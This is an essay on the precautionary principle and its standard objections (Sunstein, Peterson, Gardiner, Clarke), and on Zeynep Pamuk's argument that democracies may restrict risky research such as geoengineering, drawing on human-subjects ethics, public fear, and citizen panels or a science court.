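# Zeynep Pamuk and the precautionary principle as a political principle

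## The precautionary principle and the objections to it as a decision rule

Zeynep Pamuk is a political theorist at Oxford who argues that a democracy may restrict research before anyone has proved it dangerous. She addresses a question from an older dispute about the precautionary principle: what a society may do about a possible catastrophe while the science is unsettled.

The precautionary principle is the idea that serious possible harm can justify protective action before science has established the harm. Much of its appeal comes from past mistakes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts, regulators disregarded the chance that asbestos causes lung disease because nobody had proved the link, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. West Germany based its environmental policy on a forerunner of the principle in the mid-1970s.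 The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), where he noted that variations on it appeared in at least fourteen international documents.

Two formulations of the precautionary principle come up often. At the Rio conference on environment and development in 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is not "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in the United States, and went further. They declared that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They put the burden of proof on "the proponent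 of an activity, rather than the public". They also wanted an open and democratic process that included the people the activity might affect.

The Rio Declaration is the usual example of a weak version, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. The Wingspread Statement is the usual example of a strong one, which treats an uncertain threat as itself a reason to act. Every version specifies a harm, a state of knowledge and a remedy. In the Rio Declaration, the harm must be serious or irreversible, the knowledge can fall short of full certainty, and the remedy must be cost-effective. The Wingspread Statement drops the requirements that the harm be serious and the remedy cost-effective. Sunstein regards weak versions as truisms, useful mainly against industries that demand proof before they accept any regulation. He and most other critics direct their objections at strong versions.

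### A worked example

Many philosophers have treated the precautionary principle as a decision rule, a rule for choosing among options based on their possible outcomes. How well it works depends on what the chooser knows. Under risk, in the technical sense, she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, the probabilities, and sometimes even the possible outcomes, are unknown or disputed.

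Suppose a government must allow or ban a line of research. Allowing it yields +100 if the research is safe and −1,000 if it leads to disaster, while banning it yields 0 either way. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the probability of disaster is *p*, the expected value of allowing the research is 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. This is above zero when *p* is below 1 in 11, about 9 per cent, so a government that goes by expected value allows the research when *p* is below that threshold and bans it when *p* is above it.

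Under deep uncertainty, the government has no value for *p*, the probability of disaster. It can still follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of allowing the research is −1,000 and the worst outcome of banning it is 0, so a government that follows maximin bans the research if there is any chance of disaster, whether one in ten or one in a billion.

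A third possibility is that a pandemic is coming, the research would have produced the defence against it, and nobody ever finds that defence because the research is banned.

| | Research safe, no pandemic | Research causes disaster | Pandemic that the research would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | +100 | −1,000 | +100 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

Both options now have a worst outcome of −1,000, so maximin no longer favours either one. If the pandemic were slightly worse, at −1,001, maximin would require the government to allow the research; at −999 it would require a ban. The result depends only on which catastrophe is worse, even marginally, regardless of how likely each one is. Expected value still gives an answer if someone can supply the probabilities. With a 5 per cent chance of the pandemic, the government should allow the research as long as the chance of disaster stays below about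 13.6 per cent.

### Vagueness

Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, counts at least twenty definitions of the principle and finds them incompatible. The Rio text does not specify how bad damage must be to count as serious or how plausible a threat must be to count at all. The remedies also vary widely. The mildest version allows regulators to act without proof, stricter ones require a safety margin or the best available technology, and the strictest prohibits an activity until its backers show that it poses no appreciable risk.

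The philosopher Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, replies that a loose label can cover many exact principles, some of which escape the usual criticisms. He adds that critics who go on to call the principle impractical or unethical need a clear sense of it themselves. This is fair, and maximin is exact, but the exact versions disagree with one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail because the lake will die regardless. If the death of the lake is scored at −12 and the chemical's harm to animals that drink there at −5, maximin favours leaving the lake alone, since the worst case is then −12 rather than −17. Minimax regret, which minimises the largest gap between what one gets and the best one could have got, favours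 adding the chemical, because the largest gap is then 5 rather than 7. Each rule has defenders who call it the precautionary one. Steel observes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that a principle meant to guide policy cannot be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

### Paralysis

Sunstein's best-known objection is that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including regulation, carries some risk to health or the environment, so the principle forbids them all. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident will probably burn more coal. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one danger at a time. The pandemic column in the table illustrates this objection.

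Some defenders answer that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it, so harm from a new technology counts for more than harm from its absence. Steel rejects this because regulating is also something a government does, so the weightier duty covers the harms a regulation causes too. He relies instead on proportionality, the requirement that a precaution fit the size of the threat. He concedes that earlier writers defined the idea too loosely to meet the objection, since even a modest precaution may have side effects bad enough to trigger the principle against it. His own account requires that a precaution be no worse than the threat it addresses and that its side effects be as small as possible. Munthe similarly argues that an acceptable version of the principle must weigh the drawbacks of taking precautions against those of not taking them. He treats the paradox as a test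 that a sound version has to pass, and he sees no proof that every version fails.

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) offers a replacement that does this weighing with numbers. Her rule resembles expected value but lets a cautious chooser give extra weight to the worse outcomes. In one version, the chooser squares the probability of doing better than the worst case. Applied to the first form of the research example, this lowers the chance of disaster that the government may accept from about 9 per cent to about 4.7 per cent. If the 5 per cent chance of a pandemic is included, the limit rises to about 9.4 per cent, because the harm from the ban now counts as well. Buchak argues that policy makers who do not know how much risk other people would accept should lean towards caution, especially when future generations bear the consequences. Of the replies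 to Sunstein, this one seems to me to avoid his paradox entirely, but it needs probabilities, which are missing under deep uncertainty.

### Far-fetched threats

The participants in a 1994 European conference on the seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop an activity. Because anyone can imagine a catastrophe, this standard, read literally, would allow a mobile-phone network to be shut down over a conspiracy theory about its masts. Maximin has the same weakness, since one imagined scenario in which the research ends in ruin is enough for a ban.

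The natural repair is a threshold that limits precaution to threats with enough evidence to count as real possibilities. Among threats that meet it, a graver harm can justify action on thinner evidence, but gravity alone can't make a threat meet the threshold. This excludes the phone mast case. However, a threshold seems to require a reliable probability, and precaution is supposed to be for cases without one. Defenders answer that probabilities in such cases are usually unclear rather than absent. Scientists can often give a range and say how far to trust it.

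Combining a threat's probability with experts' confidence in that estimate is a further difficulty. Suppose a climate model puts the chance that an ice sheet collapses at 18 per cent, and experts have only 50 per cent confidence in the model. Multiplying gives 9 per cent, so lower confidence in the model weakens the case for precaution. Critics find this backwards, since poor knowledge ought to make people more careful. The best answer is that the critics have switched to a different outcome. A shaky model may well mean that something worse than predicted could happen, but that worse outcome needs its own assessment. For one fixed outcome, already the worst that anyone can realistically expect, weaker evidence does weaken the case. This answer works, but the multiplication leaves out any chance that the ice sheet collapses even if the model is wrong. The 9 per cent is therefore a minimum,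 and a regulator should not dismiss a threat merely because the minimum is below the threshold. A threshold also does not prevent paralysis, because, as Steel points out, the harms of a precaution may be credible enough to cross it too.

### Peterson's theorem

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that precaution, as a decision rule, conflicts with other rules of rational choice. He divides outcomes into fatal and nonfatal and asks only for rough comparisons of likelihood. The stronger of his two theorems, which Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out in full, is that nobody can satisfy all four of these conditions:

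- Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to end in a fatal outcome, prefer the other act, as long as the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- Trade-offs (Peterson's "Archimedean" condition): if a good nonfatal outcome becomes less likely and a worse nonfatal one more likely, some appreciable drop in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
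- Dominance: never prefer an act to one that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
- Total order: rank all the acts against one another, without cycles.

Peterson concludes that the precautionary condition must be rejected. Boyer-Kassem raises three objections to the proof. First, it assumes that the chooser can list the possible outcomes, while many writers think precaution matters most when she cannot. Second, the trade-off condition assumes that ordinary gains and losses can offset a change in the chance of catastrophe, which believers in precaution deny. Third, Peterson's version of precaution counts only the most likely way for each act to end fatally. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways of repairing it. To put numbers on his case, suppose that one method has a 10 per cent chance of killing the repair team through a single fault, and the other could kill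 them through any of eight faults at 3 per cent each. The second method is more dangerous, at 24 per cent in all, but Peterson's condition favours it because 3 per cent is less than 10.

The reactor case is a good objection to Peterson's wording, but correcting the wording does not save the principle. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, rebuilds the theorem on much weaker assumptions. His version of precaution counts every state of the world in which an act leads to its catastrophe, so it counts the eight faults together. He drops dominance and total order, and allows that some likelihoods cannot be compared and that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. In place of exact trade-offs, he assumes only that there is at least one pair of options where choosing the one appreciably more likely to end in catastrophe is acceptable. Precaution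 rules out that choice, which contradicts the assumption. Stewart also doubts that the principle has any interesting use unless someone can say, at least roughly and provisionally, what might happen.

The remaining problem is close to what Boyer-Kassem suspected, a direct conflict between precaution and trade-offs. A defender of the principle can still hold that no benefit ever justifies an appreciably higher chance of catastrophe. That position is consistent, but few people could follow it in practice.

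Stewart proposes a rule that keeps some of both. The first step keeps only the options that maximise expected value on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities. The second step chooses, from these, the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose, in the first form of the research example, that experts put the chance of disaster anywhere between 1 and 20 per cent. Allowing the research is then worth between +89 and −120, and a ban is worth 0. Both options survive the first step, and the second step selects the ban. If the experts' range were 1 to 5 per cent, only allowing the research would survive the first step, leaving the second step nothing to decide. Other philosophers reverse the order and avoid catastrophe first, which gives caution priority.

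### Gardiner's restricted maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers another solution. In a 2006 paper, he keeps maximin but limits when it applies, borrowing conditions from John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the four conditions are that the choosers have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities, that they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, that the options maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes, and that the outcomes in question are realistic.

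These conditions resolve many of the problems above. The realism condition excludes far-fetched threats, and the rule does not apply where the probabilities are well known. Gardiner thinks the rule fits climate change, as well as cases where most people already accept precaution, such as buying insurance. In his view, people who disagree about climate policy accept the rule but dispute whether its conditions hold, for instance which outcomes are unacceptable. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) reports that philosophers increasingly advocate principles of this kind, which apply only to catastrophes. Such principles are the main rival to a political defence of precaution. A political defence would start from what members of a society may decide together and impose on one another, whereas Gardiner's rule requires only a chooser, a set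 of outcomes and a view about which of them are intolerable.

These conditions limit where Gardiner's rule applies. In the first form of the research example, it supports a ban if the +100 stands for a convenience that people would hardly miss. If the +100 stands for a treatment for a common cancer, people care a great deal about the gain and the rule does not apply. It does not apply in the pandemic version either, because a ban does not guarantee an acceptable minimum. Steel objects that the conditions make the decision easy, because many rival rules also recommend a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe. The hard cases are those where both options have real drawbacks. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes even the claim that Gardiner's rule matches common intuitions about the central cases. I think Steel's objection is more damaging for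 anyone who hopes to regulate research, since the benefits are often the whole reason for doing it.

### Clarke's dilemma

Steve Clarke, a philosopher then at Oxford, argues that these difficulties create a dilemma for applying the principle to emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. In his chapter of Sollie and Düwell's *Evaluating New Technologies* (2009), he argues that weak versions, such as Rio, are compatible with ordinary cost-benefit analysis and add little to it. They stop a regulator from ignoring a risk merely because the science is incomplete, but she still weighs that risk against the benefits. Strong versions differ from cost-benefit analysis, but Clarke argues that applying them consistently leads to paradox, since banning a new technology may have a worst case of its own. He grants that Gardiner's maximin escapes the paradox, but objects that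 it covers far fewer cases than those where people invoke the strong principle.

Shifting the burden of proof, as the Wingspread group did, does not solve the problem because, as Clarke points out, the effect depends on what the proponent has to show. If she only has to give evidence that the likely benefits exceed the likely harms, the demand is weak. If she has to establish that her work carries no risk of serious harm, the demand amounts to an outright ban, and the people proposing the ban could not meet the same demand for the ban itself. So any version of the principle strong enough to stop a line of research contradicts itself, while a consistent version is too weak to support any significant restriction.

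## Pamuk's argument for restricting research under uncertainty

Clarke's dilemma is about what the precautionary principle requires a regulator to do. Pamuk asks whether a democracy is permitted to stop a line of research when nobody can confidently predict its outcome. A society permitted to ban some research can still allow it, so her position, unlike the strong precautionary principle as Sunstein describes it, does not forbid every option at once.

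Pamuk's CV (2024) lists a workshop paper from December 2015 called "Can a Democracy Limit Scientific Inquiry?" She later published her answer in an article, *Risk and Fear* (2021), and in a chapter of her book *Politics and Expertise* (2021). In both, she asks the same two questions and answers yes to each. The article opens with the logic of calls to halt research, while the chapter omits that opening and develops the rest at length.

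### The slippery slope

A slippery-slope argument opposes a first step on the ground that it will lead to a later, unacceptable one. According to Pamuk, arguments for restricting research typically have this form:

1. Researching a technology will lead to its deployment.
2. There are decisive moral reasons against deploying it.
3. Therefore, nobody should research it.

The philosopher Daniel Callies (2019) points out in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?* that the argument needs decisive reasons against deployment, because stronger reasons in favour might outweigh merely serious ones. His example is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. He doubts both that research would lead to deployment and that deployment would be wrong. Research often leads nowhere. In the pharmaceutical industry, about one compound in nine gets from research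 to development. Even a finished technology may go unused. South Africa, for example, built a nuclear bomb and then dismantled its programme. Whether deployment would be wrong depends on future conditions and on side effects that perhaps only more research could reveal.

Callies's examples are weaker than they look. A drug company tests many compounds to end up with one drug, so the failure rate of single compounds is weak evidence of whether a programme devoted to one technology will fail. South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them up. Still, Callies does show that deployment is not inevitable, which is all his argument needs.

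Pamuk accepts that scientific uncertainty makes the conclusion of such arguments hard to prove, but she adds that the conclusion is equally hard to disprove. A critic who finds a gap in the argument has not shown that the research is safe. Pamuk therefore leaves the conclusion undecided and asks when a society may restrict research despite both empirical uncertainty and normative uncertainty (uncertainty about what is valuable or right).

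Other philosophers defend weaker, precautionary versions of the slippery slope argument. Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, says critics have made the slippery slope worry about geoengineering research look weak by tying it to dubious premises, and suggests reading it as an appeal to a precautionary principle. Fumagalli (2025), in *A novel type of precautionary argument for situations of severe uncertainty*, defends a "precautionary slippery slope argument" and holds that its proponents can answer several influential objections to ordinary slippery slope arguments and to other precautionary reasoning.

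A precautionary reading can support restrictions on research that the original argument cannot. Suppose research has a 50 per cent chance of leading to deployment, and deployment has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Neither premise of the original argument is then established, but the research carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster. With the payoffs of the earlier research example, a government that goes by expected value would accept that risk because its limit is about 9 per cent, while one that follows Buchak's more cautious rule would refuse it because its limit is about 4.7 per cent.

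So a slippery slope can be a reason against research even when the slide is uncertain. But anyone who argues this way must still reach a verdict on the research, which requires a precautionary principle and raises the disputes over thresholds and over the dangers of the ban itself. Pamuk instead has to show that a society may act without such a verdict.

### Rules for research on people

Pamuk limits her argument to technologies that meet three conditions. They could bring significant benefits but pose a serious risk of harm, with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe. They involve deep uncertainty, even about which outcomes are possible. Their effects would be broad, perhaps irreversible, and would reach people who never chose to use the technology. Her main cases are geoengineering and autonomous weapons. By "restricting research" she means pausing or halting it through a moratorium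 or an indefinite ban, though she also counts measures that greatly slow it, such as limits on publishing details needed to replicate an experiment. Governments may impose these measures, or scientists may adopt them voluntarily.

Pamuk starts from the rules that already govern experiments on people. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve any study on human subjects at an institution that receives federal research funding. The rules are based on the Belmont Report of 1979, which sets out three principles. *Respect* requires researchers to treat participants as people who make their own choices, which in practice means obtaining their informed consent. *Beneficence* requires researchers to protect participants from harm and to design the study to maximize benefit and minimize harm. *Justice* requires researchers to distribute benefits and harms fairly and not concentrate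 the risks on vulnerable groups.

Pamuk gives two reasons for beginning here. First, the rules reflect careful thought about when knowledge is worth the risk of getting it, and almost everyone now accepts them. Second, they prevent some medical research that could benefit many people, because it would mean testing dangerous treatments on human beings. Anyone who accepts these rules therefore already accepts that preventing harm can take priority over pursuing knowledge.

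The rules need to change before they can cover a technology like geoengineering, because the people at risk are mostly outside the study. Review boards do not consider the harm that may result from applying the findings. They are also not allowed to consider what participants risk by staying out of a study, so a patient's poor prospects under existing treatment do not count. Pamuk wants reviewers to consider the circumstances in which people will use a technology, including how others might misuse it. Reviewers should then also consider the harm that a ban might cause. A review of geoengineering research that has to consider a warming world also has to consider what that world would be like without the research.

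### Harm from later use

Many scientists would keep the existing boundary between research and its application. Pamuk quotes the biologist Lewis Wolpert, who held that science only describes how the world is and that dangers arise when people apply it in technology. On this view, the law should regulate the application, not the research.

Pamuk considers two grounds for the boundary and rejects both. The first is that new knowledge always benefits society. That may be a safe assumption about clinical research, but when a project aims to build a technology, most of its benefits and harms come from using the technology. The second is that harm to a participant differs in kind from harm to someone affected later. Pamuk replies that if the harms are equally large and equally probable, it is hard to see why it should matter whether a scientist inflicts them during the study or someone else does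 afterwards. In some cases the boundary disappears, since a large enough geoengineering experiment would be hard to tell from deployment. In *Politics and expertise* (2022), a short summary of her book, Pamuk calls the boundary morally arbitrary.

Pamuk admits that a ban on dangerous research differs from rules that protect participants, because those rules restrain the person who would do the harm, whereas the ban restrains a scientist to prevent someone else's wrongdoing. That seems unfair unless the scientist is in some way responsible for what others do with her work. One could deny this responsibility with the Kantian argument that free agents are the only cause of their own choices, so whoever uses the technology bears all the blame. Pamuk finds this view metaphysically strange.

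Pamuk's own account relies on the concepts of recklessness and negligence. A reckless person knowingly imposes an unjustified risk on others, and a negligent person fails to foresee a risk that she reasonably should have foreseen. Scientists cannot foresee every use of their work, and Pamuk does not want to impose a heavy duty of foresight. But her argument covers only technologies with a known, plausible route to catastrophe, and research aimed at building something obviously leads to its use. The scientist's share of responsibility does not reduce the user's. For readers who remain unconvinced, Pamuk adds that the law may set stricter standards of care than private morality does, because the law's purpose is to prevent harm.

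This defeats the claim that researchers are exempt in principle. It doesn't show that any particular project is reckless, because recklessness requires an unjustified risk, and people who disagree about a technology usually disagree about whether its risks are justified. Pamuk therefore also requires that the harm be substantial, that the risk outweigh the possible benefits, and that the loss of liberty not be too great. She would demand clear evidence of short-term harms but accept plausible scenarios for long-term ones. The lower standard makes sense, since evidence about the distant future is rarely available in time, but it leaves almost nothing except the requirement of a scientifically plausible mechanism to exclude far-fetched threats.

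#### Freedom of inquiry

The traditional defence of scientific freedom rests partly on results. *The Democratization of Science* summarises it as the view that the public should pay for science but scientists should govern it, because outsiders cannot predict which research will prove fruitful and will distort it if they intervene. This is a good reason to keep politicians from choosing projects by how promising they seem. It is less persuasive against a ban on research with a known route to catastrophe, because the public is then objecting to the danger rather than to how the money is spent. Pamuk still treats freedom of inquiry as a deeply held principle that democracies have to balance against the protection of citizens.

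The form of the restriction also affects how much freedom is at stake. In her 2022 summary, Pamuk defends a democratic right to withdraw funding from certain high-risk research. A scientist who loses a public grant may look for money elsewhere, but a ban forbids the work altogether. In her chapter, Pamuk defends bans, so she has to answer the stronger form of the objection from freedom.

#### Regulating use instead

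The most serious objection, according to Pamuk, is that more research generally leads to better decisions. Research can reveal which fears are justified and produce safer versions of a technology, and governments can still regulate dangerous uses later. She agrees that waiting to regulate will often be wise, but describes three situations in which it is not.

First, research creates commitments. After years of spending, a government may deploy a technology because abandoning it or switching to something better has become too expensive. Pamuk gives the example of nuclear weapons, whose deployment is harder to prevent once their development has been permitted.

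Research can also create powerful interests. Once a company knows it can build a technology and who will profit from it, it has a reason to press officials for permission, while the people the technology would harm may not know that they are the ones at risk. An early decision takes place behind what Pamuk calls a veil of ignorance, before anyone knows enough to lobby for their own advantage.

Her last situation is psychological. Frightened citizens can act to prevent a technology before it exists, but once it exists they may feel powerless and do nothing. She draws on the political theorist Alison McQueen, who argues that an appeal to fear is healthy only if it presents people with an outcome they can still affect.

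Pamuk calls these hypotheses and says the argument would benefit from empirical research into whether moratoriums and bans work. South Africa's bomb is evidence that states can reverse even an extreme commitment, though it is a single case. The argument about interests is the most convincing of the three, but companies may know more about their interests than the veil of ignorance assumes, since they often invest because they already expect to profit. The three situations show that "wait and regulate use" is not a neutral policy. Regulators know too little about a new technology to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, it may be too entrenched to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* calls this the dilemma of knowledge and control.

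Gary Marchant, a legal scholar, and Lynda Pope make a more practical case against bans in *The Problems with Forbidding Science* (2009). They argue that law is too imprecise for complex, fast-moving research and hard to enforce because research is international. They prefer codes of conduct, restrictions on publication and voluntary standards that scientists develop. They object to legislation, but Pamuk's definition of a restriction also includes limits on publication and measures that scientists adopt voluntarily, so their position is closer to hers than their title suggests.

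Callies describes another option, the stage-gate system, which the World Health Organization has recommended for tests of genetically modified mosquitoes. A regulator decides whether a project may move from the laboratory to field trials, and then to small-scale use. This system would let society learn from research while keeping the power to stop it, which answers much of the worry about waiting. It would do less about commitments and interests, which grow as a project advances.

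Any of these measures may fail if only one country adopts it. If others continue the research, the feared technology may arrive anyway, and the country that stopped may lack the knowledge to defend itself. Pamuk replies that a national ban can work where few teams have the money or skill to continue, and that leading countries often set an example. She accepts that only an international agreement will work where the competitive advantage is large.

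### Public fear as a reason

The second question is harder. May a democracy stop research because citizens are afraid of it, before there is sufficient evidence of harm?

Pamuk returns to the principle of respect. A review board could weigh all the risks and benefits of a study by itself, yet the rules still require each participant's consent. She thinks this is both because it is valuable for people to make their own choices, even bad ones, and because people differ in what they value and fear. A participant may therefore reasonably refuse a study that the board considers safe.

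Individual consent cannot work for a technology that affects everyone, since a single refusal would stop it for all. For the same reason, no resident can veto a factory's emissions. Experts usually decide instead, without public consent. In 1975, for instance, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed among themselves to pause some research on recombinant DNA. Pamuk wants to preserve some form of consent. She argues that the collective equivalent of a patient's refusal is a democratic decision to ban a line of research, even when experts consider the evidence of harm insufficient.

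Fear matters in Pamuk's account because it is connected to autonomy. A patient may decline a procedure without proving that her fear of it is rational. If she could act only on feelings that others judged reasonable, she would not be in control of her own life. Pamuk argues that citizens of a democracy should likewise be able to shape their society according to their aversions as well as their hopes. Some technologies could change society so much that deciding whether to research them means deciding whether citizens agree to live in the changed society, which she regards as a political question.

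Pamuk argues that a society should find out whether its fears have a basis before acting on them, and that expert opinion belongs in that debate. Her claim that it might be rational "to allow an examined fear to guide reason" is limited to cases where the evidence is missing, highly uncertain or disputed.

#### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein thinks public fear of new technology often comes from predictable errors of judgement. People overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, and they neglect how likely a danger is when it is frightening enough. In one experiment, people read a vivid description of the cancer that arsenic in drinking water can cause. They would pay the same amount to remove the risk even when it was ten times higher. A government that followed such fears would spend heavily on dramatic dangers and too little on ordinary ones that kill more people.

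Pamuk's chapter contains material for a reply to Sunstein, though she does not answer him directly. She cites studies showing that people dread involuntary, uncontrollable and irreversible risks more than everyday ones with the same expected value. Someone who minds being exposed to a danger without her consent may have judged its probability correctly and be objecting to something that a count of deaths leaves out. The Philosophers' Magazine similarly traces stalemates over nuclear energy, cloning and vaccination to the assumption that emotions are irrational and that information cannot change them.

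This counts against part of the objection. Dread of an involuntary risk may express a value, but it is hard to think of a value that would make a tenfold difference in the chance of cancer irrelevant. A defender of Pamuk could correctly reply that the arsenic experiment gave people probabilities to neglect, while her argument is about cases that have none. But people can overestimate whatever comes easily to mind even when they have no probabilities. Pamuk herself observes that these technologies inspire films and novels about the end of the world. When evidence is thin, people have little with which to correct the impressions such stories leave.

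Her strongest reply is that when the science is this uncertain, experts' analysis is more likely to reflect their own assumptions, values and imagination, and possibly their self-interest. If so, leaving the decision to experts would replace one set of biases with another. This makes the two sides more equal, but it doesn't show that the public judges better. The claim that favours the public is about standing. Pamuk states in her 2022 summary that the people who will bear the risks must have a say.

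The analogy with consent is weaker. A patient who refuses to join a trial binds only herself, and the trial continues without her, whereas a majority that bans research also binds the researchers and the people the technology might have saved, some of whom may be just as afraid of going without it. Pamuk recognises that individuals cannot opt out here without limiting the freedom of others, and concludes that the decision should be collective. But then the ban's authority comes from the fairness of that decision, not from the right of patients to act on their fears.

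#### Manipulation

If fear can justify a ban, people with something to gain will try to spread it. Pamuk takes this risk seriously. She describes the campaign against autonomous weapons as "elite-led alarmism", though she sympathizes with its goal. Hope can be abused in the same way, and she notes that some scientists have presented geoengineering as the key to a utopian future. One study of news coverage found that male researchers made 97 per cent of the public assertions about geoengineering. Her remedy is to let citizens question rival experts in a public forum.

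Fear has also done some good. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* credits fear of nuclear catastrophe with helping to build public support for arms-control agreements. This suggests that fear can move governments to act, although in that case people feared weapons whose effects were already known.

### The difference from the precautionary principle

Pamuk says that her argument resembles the precautionary principle but differs from it "in crucial respects". As she describes it, the principle makes caution part of a system of expert risk management and treats fear as the default attitude to uncertain new technologies. She sees no good justification for that default, and her own argument leaves citizens free to choose hope instead. Defaulting to fear doesn't match public opinion, since people fear some technologies and welcome others, depending on their values. A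 record of past harm might justify caution about a new pesticide, but a technology without precedent has no such record.

Her framework may still favour caution more than this suggests. In research on human subjects, the review board and the participant each have a veto, and Pamuk wants decisions about new technologies to depend on both expert judgement of harm and a form of consent. If she carries over both vetoes, a majority can stop research that the experts have approved but cannot permit research that they have rejected.

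## Precaution as a principle for collective decisions

Pamuk distances herself from the precautionary principle and has published no defence of it by name, so a political reading of precaution in her terms has to be reconstructed from her work on science and democracy. She claims that scientists' values enter into their findings, so experts cannot settle the facts for everyone, and that the people who will bear a risk must have a say in it. Together these claims imply that citizens should decide whether a dangerous line of research goes ahead. Because she also denies that freedom of inquiry is unlimited, citizens may choose to ban it.

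### One chooser and many

A decision rule is advice to a single chooser, who has one set of values and will live with the result. In the first form of the research example, with a 5 per cent chance of disaster, allowing the research has an expected value of +45, so a government that goes by expected value allows it. If the gain of 100 went entirely to one half of the population and the loss of 1,000 fell entirely on the other, the first half could expect +95 and the second half −50. The total would still be +45 and the government would still allow the research, but the second half could ask what entitles the first half to expose them to that risk.

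An economist could give more weight to the unlucky half's losses, but people would then have to agree on how much more, and they disagree about values as well as facts. A political principle, which settles what people may impose on one another, deals with this disagreement directly. It concerns who may decide, by what procedure, and what justification the winners owe the losers. Two societies with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions about the same research, and both decisions could be legitimate.

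Pamuk wants citizens to decide large questions about science, such as whether to have heritable gene editing or geoengineering at all, but not everything in science. In Undark's 2024 podcast *Risky Science and Public Consent*, she said that a vote on whether a particular drug should go on the market would be technically unsound and probably a waste of time.

### Experts and the burden of proof

In her doctoral dissertation, *Examining the Experts* (2017), Pamuk argued that experts' values, assumptions and purposes shape the knowledge they produce. She therefore rejected the conventional division of labour, in which experts supply neutral facts and citizens supply values. In Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024), she gives the example of Covid, when the science behind lockdown counted deaths but left out depression, missed surgery and domestic violence.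 This reflected a choice about what to count, and the public heard little about that choice before the government acted.

Estimates of catastrophic risk involve similar choices. Stirling (2016) criticises "science based" risk assessment for reducing uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to single probabilities. *Democratising Risk* urges scholars of human extinction to state the moral and empirical assumptions in their analyses and make the field's judgements more democratic.

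On the political reading, experts can testify on whether a route from research to catastrophe is scientifically plausible, but they have no special authority on whether the risk is acceptable. Stern (2022), reviewing Pamuk's book, highlights her view that the partnership between democracy and expertise is "intrinsically unstable", because experts who claim knowledge that others cannot check may unintentionally take decisions away from the public. But experts do not always want to decide. *Judging the Science* recounts how, in 1801, the French government asked a committee of engineers to choose between two tunnel projects for a canal. The engineers decided that they were not qualified to choose and issued conflicting majority and minority opinions.

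The political reading also changes the burden of proof. The Wingspread group wanted proponents of an activity to prove it safe, and industry has often wanted regulators to prove danger, but neither can be proved under deep uncertainty. The political reading requires less than proof. People who want a restriction have to show a plausible route to serious harm. Each side then has to justify what it would impose on the other, whether that is a risk or a loss of freedom and benefits.

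This lightens the burden but does not remove it, because there must still be a default when citizens are undecided or have never considered the matter. Research must wait if it needs the public's consent in the way that a trial needs a patient's, but it can continue if a democracy is merely permitted to ban it. Pamuk's analogy with consent points to the first default. Her best-known institution fits the second, since it would hear petitions from citizens, and scientists could carry on until somebody brought one.

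### Citizen panels and the science court

Pamuk answered "Yes absolutely" when asked in the Undark podcast whether the people should be able to decide if risky science takes place. She said she had argued that "we should use democratic mechanisms to stop risky science", and sometimes to ban it.

Pamuk dislikes ballot measures, because voters often do not know what the issue is when they arrive to vote. She prefers panels of citizens, chosen at random like juries, who would listen to experts, deliberate and vote. The state could pay them for their time and make service compulsory. Governments have mostly used such panels for smaller questions, such as the age at which cancer screening should start or whether to return wolves to a national park. For research with planetary consequences, she imagines a national convention of perhaps hundreds of people.

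Her other proposal, the science court, comes from the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued for one in the 1960s and 1970s. In Pamuk's version, according to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2022), a citizen jury would question experts to bring out doubtful assumptions and errors. Experts with opposing views would debate in front of the jury, which would then weigh the risks and benefits by its own values. In ordinary deliberation, people with less knowledge and authority tend to defer to people with more. The adversarial format is meant to help with this, because jurors cannot simply defer to experts who contradict each other.

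Pamuk designed the court to evaluate policies on which experts disagree, and she made her case for bans separately. In the podcast she said she had never put the two together but saw no reason not to.

Alta Charo, an emeritus professor of law and bioethics who appeared with Pamuk, would give the public a smaller role. People had told Charo after some of her talks that they feared a bite from a genetically engineered mosquito would turn them into mosquitoes. She would let the public say how much it values a benefit and how much risk it will tolerate, and then hand the decision to technical experts appointed through democratic processes. She was also nervous about creating a new branch of government without seeing the details. Pamuk replied that misunderstanding is a reason to explain the science better. She said that releasing the mosquitoes over the objections of a frightened public would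 make people trust scientists even less.

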